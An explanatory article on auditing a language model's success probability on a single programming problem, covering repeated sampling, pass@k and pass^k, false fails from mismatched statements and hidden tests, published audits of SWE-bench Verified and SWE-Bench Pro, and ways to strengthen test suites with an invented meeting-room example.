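# Auditing how solvable a programming problem is for a language model

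## What a solvability audit does

A solvability audit measures how often a particular language model writes a correct program for a particular programming problem. A language model produces text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The auditor therefore gives the model the same prompt many times, runs every program it writes, and reports how many work.

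An audit differs from a benchmark, which averages over a collection of problems to compare models. The average is a poor guide to any single problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per exercise. But a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9 on an exercise in adding one to every number in a list, and with probability 0.005 on an exercise in unscrambling a string.

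### The inputs, and an invented problem

The auditor needs a problem statement, a set of hidden tests and a reference solution. The model receives only the statement, which describes the problem in plain English and may include a worked example or two. The hidden tests are inputs with their expected outputs, or small checking programs where more than one output would be correct. They are hidden because a model that had them could write a program that just looks up the expected outputs. The reference solution is a program the auditor believes is correct.

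The meeting-room problem is an invented example. Its statement is: "Given the start and end times of a list of meetings, return the fewest rooms needed to hold them all." For meetings at 9:00–10:30, 10:00–11:00 and 11:30–12:00, the answer is two, because the first two meetings overlap and the last can reuse either room. A reference solution might sort all the start and end times together and go through them in order, adding one to a counter at each start and subtracting one at each end. The answer is the highest value the counter reaches.

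The statement does not specify whether a meeting that ends at 10:00 can share a room with one that starts at 10:00. In the invented audit, whoever wrote the hidden tests assumed that it can, so the expected answer for meetings at 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 is one. A program that processes the start before the end at 10:00 returns two and fails, although its reading is consistent with the statement. Such a rejection, called a false fail, lowers the model's score because of a defect in the problem.

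The reference solution never reaches the model either. The auditor first uses it to check the tests. If a program believed correct fails them, the program or the tests must be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends having a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grading works. For *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) built 49 problems with hidden tests and first checked for tests that required something the prompt didn't state. Running the known solutions against the whole test suite then exposed errors in the tests of two more problems, which the first inspection could not have caught. The auditor can also use the reference solution's running time to set a fair time limit.

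### One run from end to end

With the inputs ready, the auditor of the invented meeting-room problem sends the statement to the model twenty times, each time in a new conversation so that no attempt can build on an earlier one. Each reply contains one program, called a candidate. The auditor saves all twenty candidates, then runs them one by one in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from reaching the host machine, the network or the grading code. A candidate passes if it gives the right output on every hidden test within the time limit, and fails otherwise.

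In this first run, 9 of the 20 candidates pass. The report gives that count along with the model version, date, prompt, settings and limits. The auditor has to read the 11 failing candidates to find out how many get the scheduling wrong and how many handle 10:00 in a defensible way.

The software for an audit can be simple. In Northeastern University's course assignment *Programming Capabilities*, students build most of it for a very small model. One program generates 20 samples for each HumanEval exercise and saves them to disk. A second program loads the samples, runs each with a five-second limit and prints the mean pass rate, which should be between 10% and 12%. The assignment separates generation from execution so that a failure in one does not ruin the other and the two can run on different machines.

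In *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026), Kaltchenko and Tiwana, two teachers at Wilfrid Laurier University, report something close to a full audit of their own homework. They took three introductory quantum programming assignments that they had modified to deter AI use, for instance by giving each student different parameters. They fixed one version of each and gave it to ChatGPT in 50 separate sessions, without the instructor's solution or the expected answers. All 150 final submissions ran and passed the grader. Hiding the answers did not make the problems harder, since ChatGPT could work them out from the public instructions. The result is strong evidence, but only about those three fixed versions. The graders also mostly compared outputs without checking every submitted circuit, so a submission could pass with the right results but an incorrect circuit.

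### The success probability and the configuration

An audit estimates the success probability p, which is the chance that one fresh attempt passes the hidden tests. In the invented run, the estimate is 9 out of 20, or 0.45. The true value of p could be somewhat higher or lower, and another twenty attempts would probably give a different count.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines p for a given task, a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. (An agent is a model that works in several steps with tools, such as a command line.) Under these conditions, p is a single number, generally unknown, and only the outcome of each attempt is random. A different agent can have a different p on the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu compare this to a school assignment, which may have an intended level of difficulty and still be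 harder for one pupil than for another.

The configuration is everything that stays fixed during an audit: the model version, the prompt, the settings, the tools, the time and memory limits, the tests, the grading code and the harness. The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and collects its answer.

Some of these items seem mundane but still affect the success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with the same harness on the same command-line tasks, varying only how much memory and processor capacity each task could use. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Part of the reason is that some models begin a statistics task by installing a large set of standard packages, and under a tight memory limit the installation crashes before the model has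 written any of its solution.

Tools probably matter more, though the evidence is weaker. The World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* describes how a hiring team gave several AI products a past version of its own coding test. Copilot, which could not run its code, scored 55.5% on the R version. Two agents that could read the data files, run their code and correct errors scored 78% and 80%. The team attributes the gap to the ability to run code, but the products also used different models, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The scores are also marks on a rubric rather than pass rates on hidden tests.

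The configuration also includes the rules for human help, which can greatly change the measured success rate, as the quantum homework shows. Kaltchenko and Tiwana kept complete records of nine sessions. In eight of them, the first notebook stopped at a missing drawing package, and the operator was allowed to pass the error back or install the package. All nine sessions count as successes under that rule, but only one would if the first notebook had to run without help. Both rules are reasonable (the looser one is closer to what a student would do), but they define different values of p.

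### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

Audits report p, the chance that a single attempt passes, as pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes, which rises as k grows, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k of them pass, which falls. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k on the grounds that such agents must succeed reliably.

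The two can differ widely on the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding on at least one of the three is above 98%.

Whether pass@1 or pass@k is more relevant depends on whether anyone can tell a working program from a broken one. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is like having an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k samples. Suppose a student submits the model's programs to a course website that grades each one immediately and allows ten tries. The website is roughly such an oracle, so pass@10 describes the student's chance of success fairly well. If the student can hand in only one program and has to wait a week for the mark, pass@1 is the better guide.

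A pass@1 figure may also be based on very little data. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for too often computing it from a single run and too rarely reporting the number of runs. On a benchmark of several hundred problems, a single run at least averages over the problems. In an audit of one problem, it gives only a pass or a fail, and a pass is plausible whether p is 0.9 or 0.3.

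### Why auditors run the programs

Running untrusted code is inconvenient, so for years many researchers instead compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference program. Some required an exact match, while others used BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share.

An exact match can reject a correct program, because programs with different text can do the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which are equivalent when b is a true-or-false value, yet an exact match rejects one of them. Their system translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs, and they judged it by whether the programs compiled and passed both public and hidden tests. Their results also show that a program can fail even when most of its lines work. Taken one at a time,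 84% to 87% of the system's first-choice lines worked, but only 17.8% of the whole programs assembled from those lines worked on one test set and 30.7% on the other.

Chen and colleagues then measured text similarity directly by computing BLEU scores for Codex's programs against the reference solutions. They compared the scores of programs that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. The two groups overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. This is strong evidence against grading by text similarity, because the program most similar to the reference could be a broken one.

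Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, and later papers usually repeat the attribution. This is broadly right, but the 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues used a slightly different measure. Its "success rate at *B*" counts how often a search that may compile and try up to *B* programs finds one that passes. The rate was 44.7% with 100 tries, compared with 25.6% for the first-choice translation alone. Pass@k involves no search, and its k attempts are independent.

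Execution is only as reliable as the tests, and a thin set of tests lets wrong programs through (false passes). Tests also don't capture everything a person might want from a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) gave ten university homework assignments to nine models, used an automatic grader, and then had two teaching assistants read the results. The assistants marked down programs that passed the tests but ignored an instruction, such as to use a particular style of recursion.

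### Who needs the answer

Teachers, for example, have to decide whether homework still shows anything about the student who hands it in. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 workshop where about seventy computing educators discussed this problem. One participant said that programming assignments that resist AI are no longer possible, and a facilitator replied that they are possible but last perhaps a semester. Nothing was measured at the workshop, so these are only impressions. If the facilitator is right, a teacher would have to repeat the audit about as often as the course runs.

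Employers who set coding tests have the same worry. HackerRank, which supplies such tests, checks its question library every month and flags the coding questions that AI tools can solve so that employers can leave them out, according to its *AI Solvability Indicator and Filter*. A yes-or-no flag hides the choice of how high p must be for a question to count as solvable. Other employers do the testing themselves. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes Anthropic's take-home test for engineering candidates, which more than 1,000 people completed. When Claude Opus 4 outperformed most of the human applicants, Hume found where the model began to struggle and made that the starting point of a new version. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within the new two-hour limit, and Hume had to design another test.

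An employer may welcome a problem that no model solves, but someone building a benchmark or training set has reason to suspect that the problem is broken. Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this check in 2021. They had Codex attempt each candidate training problem 100 times and discarded any problem that no attempt passed as either ambiguous or too difficult, though they could not tell which. When a stronger model fails, the problem is more likely to be at fault. Anthropic advises in its guide that zero passes in 100 attempts by a leading model most often indicates a broken task.

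The number of problems that look suspect still depends on which model attempts them. *X-Coder* (2026), which generated its own training problems, used OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high effort setting to estimate how many were faulty. GPT-5's program passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases on 3.07% of the problems, compared with 9.57% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder who relied on Gemini would therefore have suspected about three times as many problems, most of which GPT-5 could at least partly solve.

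## Checking the problem statement against the hidden tests

A problem is fit for an audit when every program that satisfies the statement passes the hidden tests and every other program fails them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used this criterion to repair a popular coding benchmark. An audit underestimates the model if a correct program fails the tests and overestimates it if a wrong program passes.

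False fails are harder to prove than false passes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong program that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a program that fails may simply be wrong. Someone has to judge whether it meets a problem statement written in ordinary English.

Most of the evidence on false fails comes from SWE-bench and its successors. Each task in these benchmarks starts from a real bug report or feature request (an issue) in an open-source project. The model gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a patch (a change to that code). The developer who made the original change wrote the hidden tests to confirm that particular fix, so the tests often depend on details missing from the issue. Short self-contained exercises are less likely to have this problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training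 Coding Agents?*, note that in competitive programming the statement fully specifies which outputs are correct. The error rates from repository tasks are therefore probably too high for homework exercises, though an exercise can have the same flaw, as the invented meeting-room problem does.

### How a correct program comes to fail

Hidden tests sometimes depend on a name that the problem statement doesn't include. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The hidden tests import get_annotation, a function that the original developer wrote and that isn't mentioned in the issue. A model that adds the type hints without creating a function of that name fails at the import, before any test of the diagrams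 runs.

Tests can also cover work that the statement leaves out. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original change fixed three bugs in one function, but the statement describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI calls the pylint tests narrow and the sympy tests wide.

In other tasks, the tests accept only one of several possible behaviors, chosen arbitrarily. One task, from the web framework Django, is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests pass only if the code returns the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu observe that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That fix would fail the tests even though it stops the crash.

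Some problem statements also directly contradict the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) shows a task whose statement specifies the exact output, including a single space at the start of a line. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails the task.

The grading setup may also be at fault. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks in which the list of required tests named a whole file, so any unrelated failure in that file made a correct patch fail. In another task, the environment lacked a piece of security software, the test run skipped the relevant test, and the grading code counted the skip as a failure.

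### Grading answers whose result is already known

An auditor can catch some of these faults before running the model. The easiest check is to grade the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. For a repository task, the empty answer is the original code, unchanged. If the empty answer passes, either the tests check nothing relevant or the grading code passes every submission. Dan and colleagues ran both checks on the 642 tasks they released, and every reference patch passed and every empty one failed.

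Some benchmarks are published with tests that their own reference solutions fail. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports many such tests in ProgramBench, another coding benchmark. In one task, the grader ignores 79 of them, about a tenth of the total. Ignoring such tests is better than using them, but an auditor who finds this many would do well to read the rest of the suite closely.

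The auditor should then grade the reference solution repeatedly, because a test that depends on timing or memory can pass on one run and fail on the next. Dan and colleagues found that one test-running tool started up to 128 parallel workers on small test files and crashed, reporting that no tests had run, so they limited it to four workers. An intermittent fault limits the success rate a model can achieve. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct program in ten, a model that is always right will score about 0.9. Ten runs of the reference solution would miss a fault that frequent about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and thirty runs would miss it about 4% of the time.

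A badly flawed problem can pass all of these checks. A passing reference solution shows that a pass is attainable, as Zhang and colleagues put it, but not that every correct fix will pass. The pylint reference solution passes its tests because the same change introduced both get_annotation and the tests that import it.

### Reading the tests against the statement

The auditor therefore has to check where a solver could have learned what each assertion in the tests requires. (An assertion is a single check, for instance that a function returns 2 for a given input.) *Relic* (2026) offers a simple rule that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. For example, if the statement asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, it is fair to test the program on a JSON file the model has never seen. But if the statement asks only for JSON and CSV, tests that include YAML enforce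 an unpublished requirement.

A hidden test can fairly check a requirement that the problem statement doesn't spell out, as long as a solver can infer it. In the meeting-room problem, a test with an empty list of meetings is fair because the answer can only be zero rooms. A test with meetings at 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 is unfair because one room and two rooms are both defensible answers. Zhang and colleagues accept requirements that a solver can infer from the surrounding code, such as a naming convention. *SWE-sweep* (2026) allows a test to check the exact wording of an error message only if that wording is part of the project's contract.

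Some gaps in a problem statement are easy for a human reader to overlook. For example, the checklist in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) has an item for essential information that the statement links to but does not quote. A person may not notice this gap because they would simply open the link, which a model without network access cannot do.

Aggarwal and Hu turned this kind of reading into a procedure for language models. The prompt describes competent developers who work on the project and have read the statement, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The model must judge whether every correct fix they might write would pass. It lists everything the tests require and marks each item as settled by the statement, settled by convention, or open. For each open item, it then has to describe a reasonable fix that would fail. Human auditors could adopt that last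 step too, because a complaint about an unfair test is hard to assess until someone describes a correct program that the test rejects.

They used two judges from different companies and flagged a task only when both judges considered it flawed. The pair caught 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had identified as flawed and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. These are good results, but both groups consist of clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

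Zhang and colleagues went further and ran the alternative fixes. They used two families of models to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. When either family flagged an assertion, coding agents wrote patches that followed the statement but differed from the reference solution in the flagged detail, then ran the hidden tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a patch that the model that wrote it had rated a reasonable reading of the statement. For 374 tasks, mostly ones with conflicting or uncertain ratings, each family reviewed the other's patch and the two debated. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

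Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. Running a patch shows whether the tests reject it, but whether the patch was reasonable is a model's opinion. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. On 33 of them, both agreed that neither the problem statement nor the code determined the detail being tested. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, but probably not far too high.

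Someone auditing a single problem may not need the full procedure. One model's rating alone, made without executing anything, matched the final verdict on 91% of the SWE-Gym tasks, and the other model's rating matched it on 95%. These figures are slightly inflated because the same models helped produce the verdicts.

### Solving the problem blind

A more direct check is to give the statement to someone who hasn't seen the reference and see whether their program passes. When Dan and colleagues' engineers corrected an instruction, the edit went into the benchmark only if another engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor the reference, could write a passing program from the new text.

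A blind failure gives the auditor a concrete program to examine. A blind pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the criterion concerns every correct program and one solver may simply make the same choice as whoever wrote the tests. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where both judges could name a choice the statement left open, such as the order of a list or the text of an error, yet nearly all leading agents passed. Using two or three blind solvers would be safer, since a single one would have missed those gaps and could easily miss the one in the meeting-room problem by assuming that touching meetings share a room.

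These checks matter because people tend to blame the model. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built 23 tasks in reviving old software and rebuilding engineering tools. They logged 28 defects in their own hidden grading programs, 24 of which rejected correct work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. Among other practices, they now recommend investigating when independently written solutions agree with one another but the grader rejects them, and testing whether the method prescribed in the problem statement can reach the score required to pass.

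An auditor can also wrongly blame the tests for an agent's mistake, and should look for the missing detail in the statement before calling a failure false. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up features in stages, examined failures where the agent's code and the hidden tests did not fit together. Of the names missing from the agents' code, 44.1% appeared in the specification for the current stage and another 30.5% in the specification for an earlier stage, so the agents had been careless in those cases.

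For requirements that really are unstated, *TestJack* (2026) uses the behavior of several models to decide whether the prompt is at fault, and concludes that it is if most of them skip the requirement. This is practical, but it measures how common a reading of the statement is, and an uncommon reading can still be correct.

### OpenAI's two audits

Even careful screening misses many flawed tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to filter out those with unfair tests or vague problem statements, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 of those tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they raised.

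OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or statements of 59.4% of the 138 problems. Of all 138, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws. OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the original fixes, which can let them pass a test that no one could satisfy from the statement alone.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, where flawed tests ought to be concentrated. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) rightly warns against extending it to the whole benchmark. The audit found flawed tests in 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 23% of all 500.

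OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. People had added written requirements and descriptions of new functions to its problem statements to prevent this kind of mismatch. In July 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The second, in which five engineers looked at each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30%.

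The reviewers sorted the flaws into four kinds: tests that enforce details absent from the prompt, prompts that omit requirements a solver couldn't infer, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little. The last kind lets incomplete fixes pass, so the 30% includes some tasks that are too easy. In the engineers' review, 9.4% of all tasks had this as their main flaw, while the agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%.

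Audits like these support Anthropic's advice to suspect the problem when a leading model never solves it. Zhang and colleagues studied a sample of SWE-Gym tasks using a small, much weaker model. Of the tasks it failed on all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, as did 20% of the tasks it solved on some attempts. A middling score therefore doesn't prove that a problem is sound, so the 9 passes out of 20 in the invented audit would not have been enough to clear the meeting-room problem.

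### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the same 731 tasks. After fixing 40 faulty task environments, they ran an automated audit that sent 387 tasks to engineers for revision. They then used two models to look for remaining faults. One compared each statement with its tests and reference patch. The other reviewed the failed runs of four strong agent setups and attributed each failure to the agent or the task.

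Reading the failures revealed 39 tasks that the comparison had missed, since some flaws show only when the tests reject a capable agent's reasonable solution. In one such task, the model must list the installed macOS applications. According to the statement, it should use the name of an application's directory if the application's name is unreadable, so two setups reported "Sample.app". The tests require "Sample", because the reference patch strips the ending. After this detail was added to the statement, all five systems tested solved the task, which no setup had solved before.

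Together the two methods flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers ruled on every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. It took them 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, which gives a rough idea of what one careful review costs. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. A final pass over the whole set then made small edits to 340 more. In total the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, and they counted each under the defect that its main edit addressed:

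| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the statement omits | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Statement gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate for the same tasks. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. OpenAI counted tasks that reviewers judged broken, and only among the 286 that its filter had flagged. Dan and colleagues counted every task they discarded or in which they changed a task-specific file. For 223 tasks, the only such change was to grading files. Often the change narrowed a script that had been running a whole project's tests, a fault that didn't necessarily affect every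 result. Fifteen more edits, in the miscellaneous row, fixed no defect. Without the grading row, 233 tasks remain, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the categories don't match exactly.

Missing requirements and contradictions alone account for 156 tasks, or 21%. A forum commenter who audited the full set reported a similar result, with 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The commenter gave few details of the method, so the agreement is weak evidence. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of tasks for tests that go beyond the statement. Their threshold is lower because they flag a task if a single assertion rejects one reasonable fix, even if most developers would never write that fix.

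A fair estimate is that a fifth to a third of SWE-Bench Pro tasks can produce false fails because of their statements and tests. The lower figure tends to count tasks that someone judged worth repairing, while the higher one includes every task where a reasonable program could fail the tests.

### What a missing name costs

The unstated requirements in the table include names that the tests use but the statement never gives. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measured the effect of adding such names to the statement in 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks where the solution must use a new name that the tests expect and the issue omits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of the tasks without hints and 73.5% when given each name, its location and, for functions, the inputs it takes. Two weaker models also improved, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 10.3% to 29.4% and MiniMax M2.5 from 2.9% to 14.7%.

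These figures come from one attempt per task, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. On three other Python benchmarks, the same hints made little difference. For Luna, the bare names didn't help (54.4%). That makes sense if the tests call a function with particular inputs, because the function's name alone doesn't show how the tests will use it.

More information raises the score further but makes it harder to interpret. When the hints also described what each piece of code should do, DeepSeek's pass rate rose from 29.4% to 72.1%. A language model had written those descriptions with access to the reference patch. For a function that picks a language setting, the short hint gave its name, file and inputs. The full hint was thirteen times as long and named the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. That leaves the solver much less to work out. The pass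 rate alone doesn't show whether the hints fairly clarified the problem or gave away the solution, so someone has to read the added text.

### Change the statement, change the tests, or discard the problem

Dan and colleagues required the statement to mention any behavior that the reference adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference implements it. They refused to alter a test to match a statement, arguing that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. They generally discarded a task if its tests were at fault. They also discarded a task if a test checked details of how the reference was written, because stating those details would give the solution away.

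Zhang and colleagues also prefer to repair the statement, because the flaws in their tasks usually come from requirements the issue leaves out. They added the missing requirements, then checked each repaired task for leaked solutions and repeated the full audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed both checks, which suggests that repairing a statement without giving away the solution is hard.

Other auditors are willing to change the tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate September 2026 revision of the benchmark, began with 119 tasks that had publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. Aggarwal and Hu attribute 75 of these revisions to overly narrow tests. Its makers checked their revisions with trial runs by models, whereas Dan and colleagues used a person working blind.

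*Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives a clear example of a test repair that seems right. The problem statement requires a program to accept a description in one text format. The tests checked this but also required the program to convert descriptions from a second format, which the statement did not require. The repaired tests dropped the conversion and kept the stated requirement, and three patches by Anthropic's Opus model then passed. Adding the conversion to the statement instead would have made the problem bigger only to match an accidental requirement in the tests.

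Loosening a test can also let wrong programs pass. Aggarwal and Hu measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix on flagged tasks, had a model loosen the unstated requirements, and graded the patches again; 61% passed. For comparison, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

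The 61% certainly includes some wrong patches, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. For example, one loosened test was meant to allow for different installation paths, but it would accept any absolute path containing the word "pylint", including ones that make no sense. The gap between 61% and 29% is still large enough to support the researchers' main claim that many of the rejected patches were correct.

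For an audit of a single problem, I would not treat either policy as binding.

Whether to change the tests or the statement depends more on the purpose of the audit. A teacher whose students already have the statement should usually correct the tests, since grading the students with the same tests may be unfair. Someone preparing a new problem can still edit the statement and keep the tests strict. If the tests change, the auditor can regrade the saved candidates with almost no extra computation. If the statement changes, the model has to generate new candidates, because the old ones answer a different question.

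In the invented meeting-room audit, the statement is still a draft, so the auditor adds one sentence: "A meeting may start in a room at the moment another meeting there ends." This settles the 10:00 case without helping with the scheduling itself. The auditor then asks the model for 20 new candidates, and 15 pass, up from 9. The estimate of p rises from 0.45 to 0.75, although the model, tests and reference are unchanged.

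Two runs of twenty can differ by several passes through luck alone. To check that the sentence made the difference, the auditor can regrade the original twenty candidates without the tests that involve touching meetings. If several of the 11 failures now pass, the old statement was lowering the model's score. Repairs to real tasks can have effects at least this large. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, adding one sentence to a task raised its passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. Across all their repaired tasks, the average gain was 2.1 passes out of eight, while tasks they retested without repairing showed no average change.

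## How well the hidden tests catch wrong programs

With the invented meeting-room problem's statement repaired, 15 of the 20 candidates pass the hidden tests. That count is too high if any of the 15 has a bug that the tests don't reveal. Such a false pass is easy to overlook, because an auditor has little reason to reread a program that passed.

### Why a finite suite lets wrong programs through

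A test suite runs a program on perhaps a hundred inputs out of a practically unlimited number, and a wrong program often gives the right output on most inputs. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a suite of 100 random inputs misses the bug about 90% of the time (0.999^100), and a suite of 1,000 misses it about 37% of the time.

Well-chosen test inputs help more than a larger number of random ones. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 64 candidate programs per problem and picked the one whose outputs agreed most often with the others'. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 of the official test inputs led to much better picks than 64 random inputs did.

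Even the official test suites of programming contests have gaps. On the contest site Codeforces, competitors can earn points by "hacking", or finding an input that breaks a rival's program after it has passed the preset tests. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports 393,382 successful hacks in about a million attempts. Most made the program give a wrong answer, and the next largest group made it exceed the time limit. The paper also cites a 2023 study of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, in which extra random tests exposed wrong accepted programs for 43.1% of 939 problems. A problem counts toward that figure if even one of its several hundred accepted programs is wrong, so the share of wrong programs is much lower.

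Papers on this subject use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Hort and Moonen call a wrong program that passes a false negative, because the tests missed its bug. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the same program a false positive, because the tests accepted it. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

### The tests that are usually missing

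Many test suites lack boundary cases. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined ten wrong programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. One program could not handle an empty list. Another was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues caution that these exercises often don't specify what to do in edge cases, so some of the failures are debatable.

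A test can also check the right behavior but use an input that doesn't expose the bug. For *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the researchers wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs to try out their tests, which caught fifteen. The sixteenth rearranges a list it should leave alone. The only test for this uses a list already in order, so rearranging it changes nothing.

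Tests often lack large inputs too. A correct but slow algorithm finishes in time on small inputs, so only a large input can expose it. One of the ten programs that Stroebl and colleagues read passed the original tests but ran out of time on larger inputs.

Problems with several valid answers need a checker, a program that tests whether an output follows the problem's rules. If the meeting-room problem asked for a room number for every meeting, many outputs would be correct. The checker would have to confirm that no two overlapping meetings share a room and that the schedule uses as few rooms as possible. Without the second check, a program that gives every meeting its own room would pass.

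Writing checkers takes work, so some benchmark builders drop the problems that need them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for *OJBench*, a set of 232 problems from Chinese and international contests. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead wrote custom checkers for the 6 of their 39 USACO problems that needed them.

### How to strengthen a suite

A sensible first step is to write a validator, a program that rejects any input the problem statement rules out. Without one, new tests can create false fails, because a correct program may crash on an input it was never meant to handle. In AutoCode, a language model writes 40 sample inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that sorts the most samples correctly.

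Illegal inputs can also make a test suite look stronger than it is. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed such inputs from an existing collection of contest tests. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few had failed only on the illegal inputs.

With a validator, the auditor can test every small input. In the meeting-room problem, if all times are whole hours from 9:00 to 13:00, there are ten possible meetings and 1,111 possible lists of up to three meetings. These include the empty list, identical meetings and back-to-back meetings, and a computer can run a program on all of them in moments.

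The expected outputs for these inputs should come from a brute-force solution, a program too slow for real use but simple enough to trust. For the meeting-room problem, it could take each meeting's start time, count the meetings in progress at that moment and return the highest count. The auditor then runs the reference solution on the same inputs. Any disagreement means one of the two programs is wrong, so this check should come before the auditor uses the reference solution to produce the expected outputs for the larger tests.

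Small inputs can't expose slow programs, so the auditor also needs worst-case generators, which build large inputs designed to take as long as possible. Size alone may not be enough. For example, one program for the meeting-room problem keeps a list of rooms and searches it for a free one each time a meeting starts. The program is fast when few meetings overlap because the list stays short, but when all of them overlap, the list grows with every meeting and the searches take longer.

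In the invented audit, all 15 passing candidates agree with the brute-force solution on the 1,111 small inputs. The auditor then adds a test with 200,000 meetings that all overlap. The correct answer must be 200,000 rooms, so the auditor can check the output without the reference solution. Three candidates exceed the time limit. Two use the brute-force method, which needs 40 billion checks here, and the third searches a growing list of rooms.

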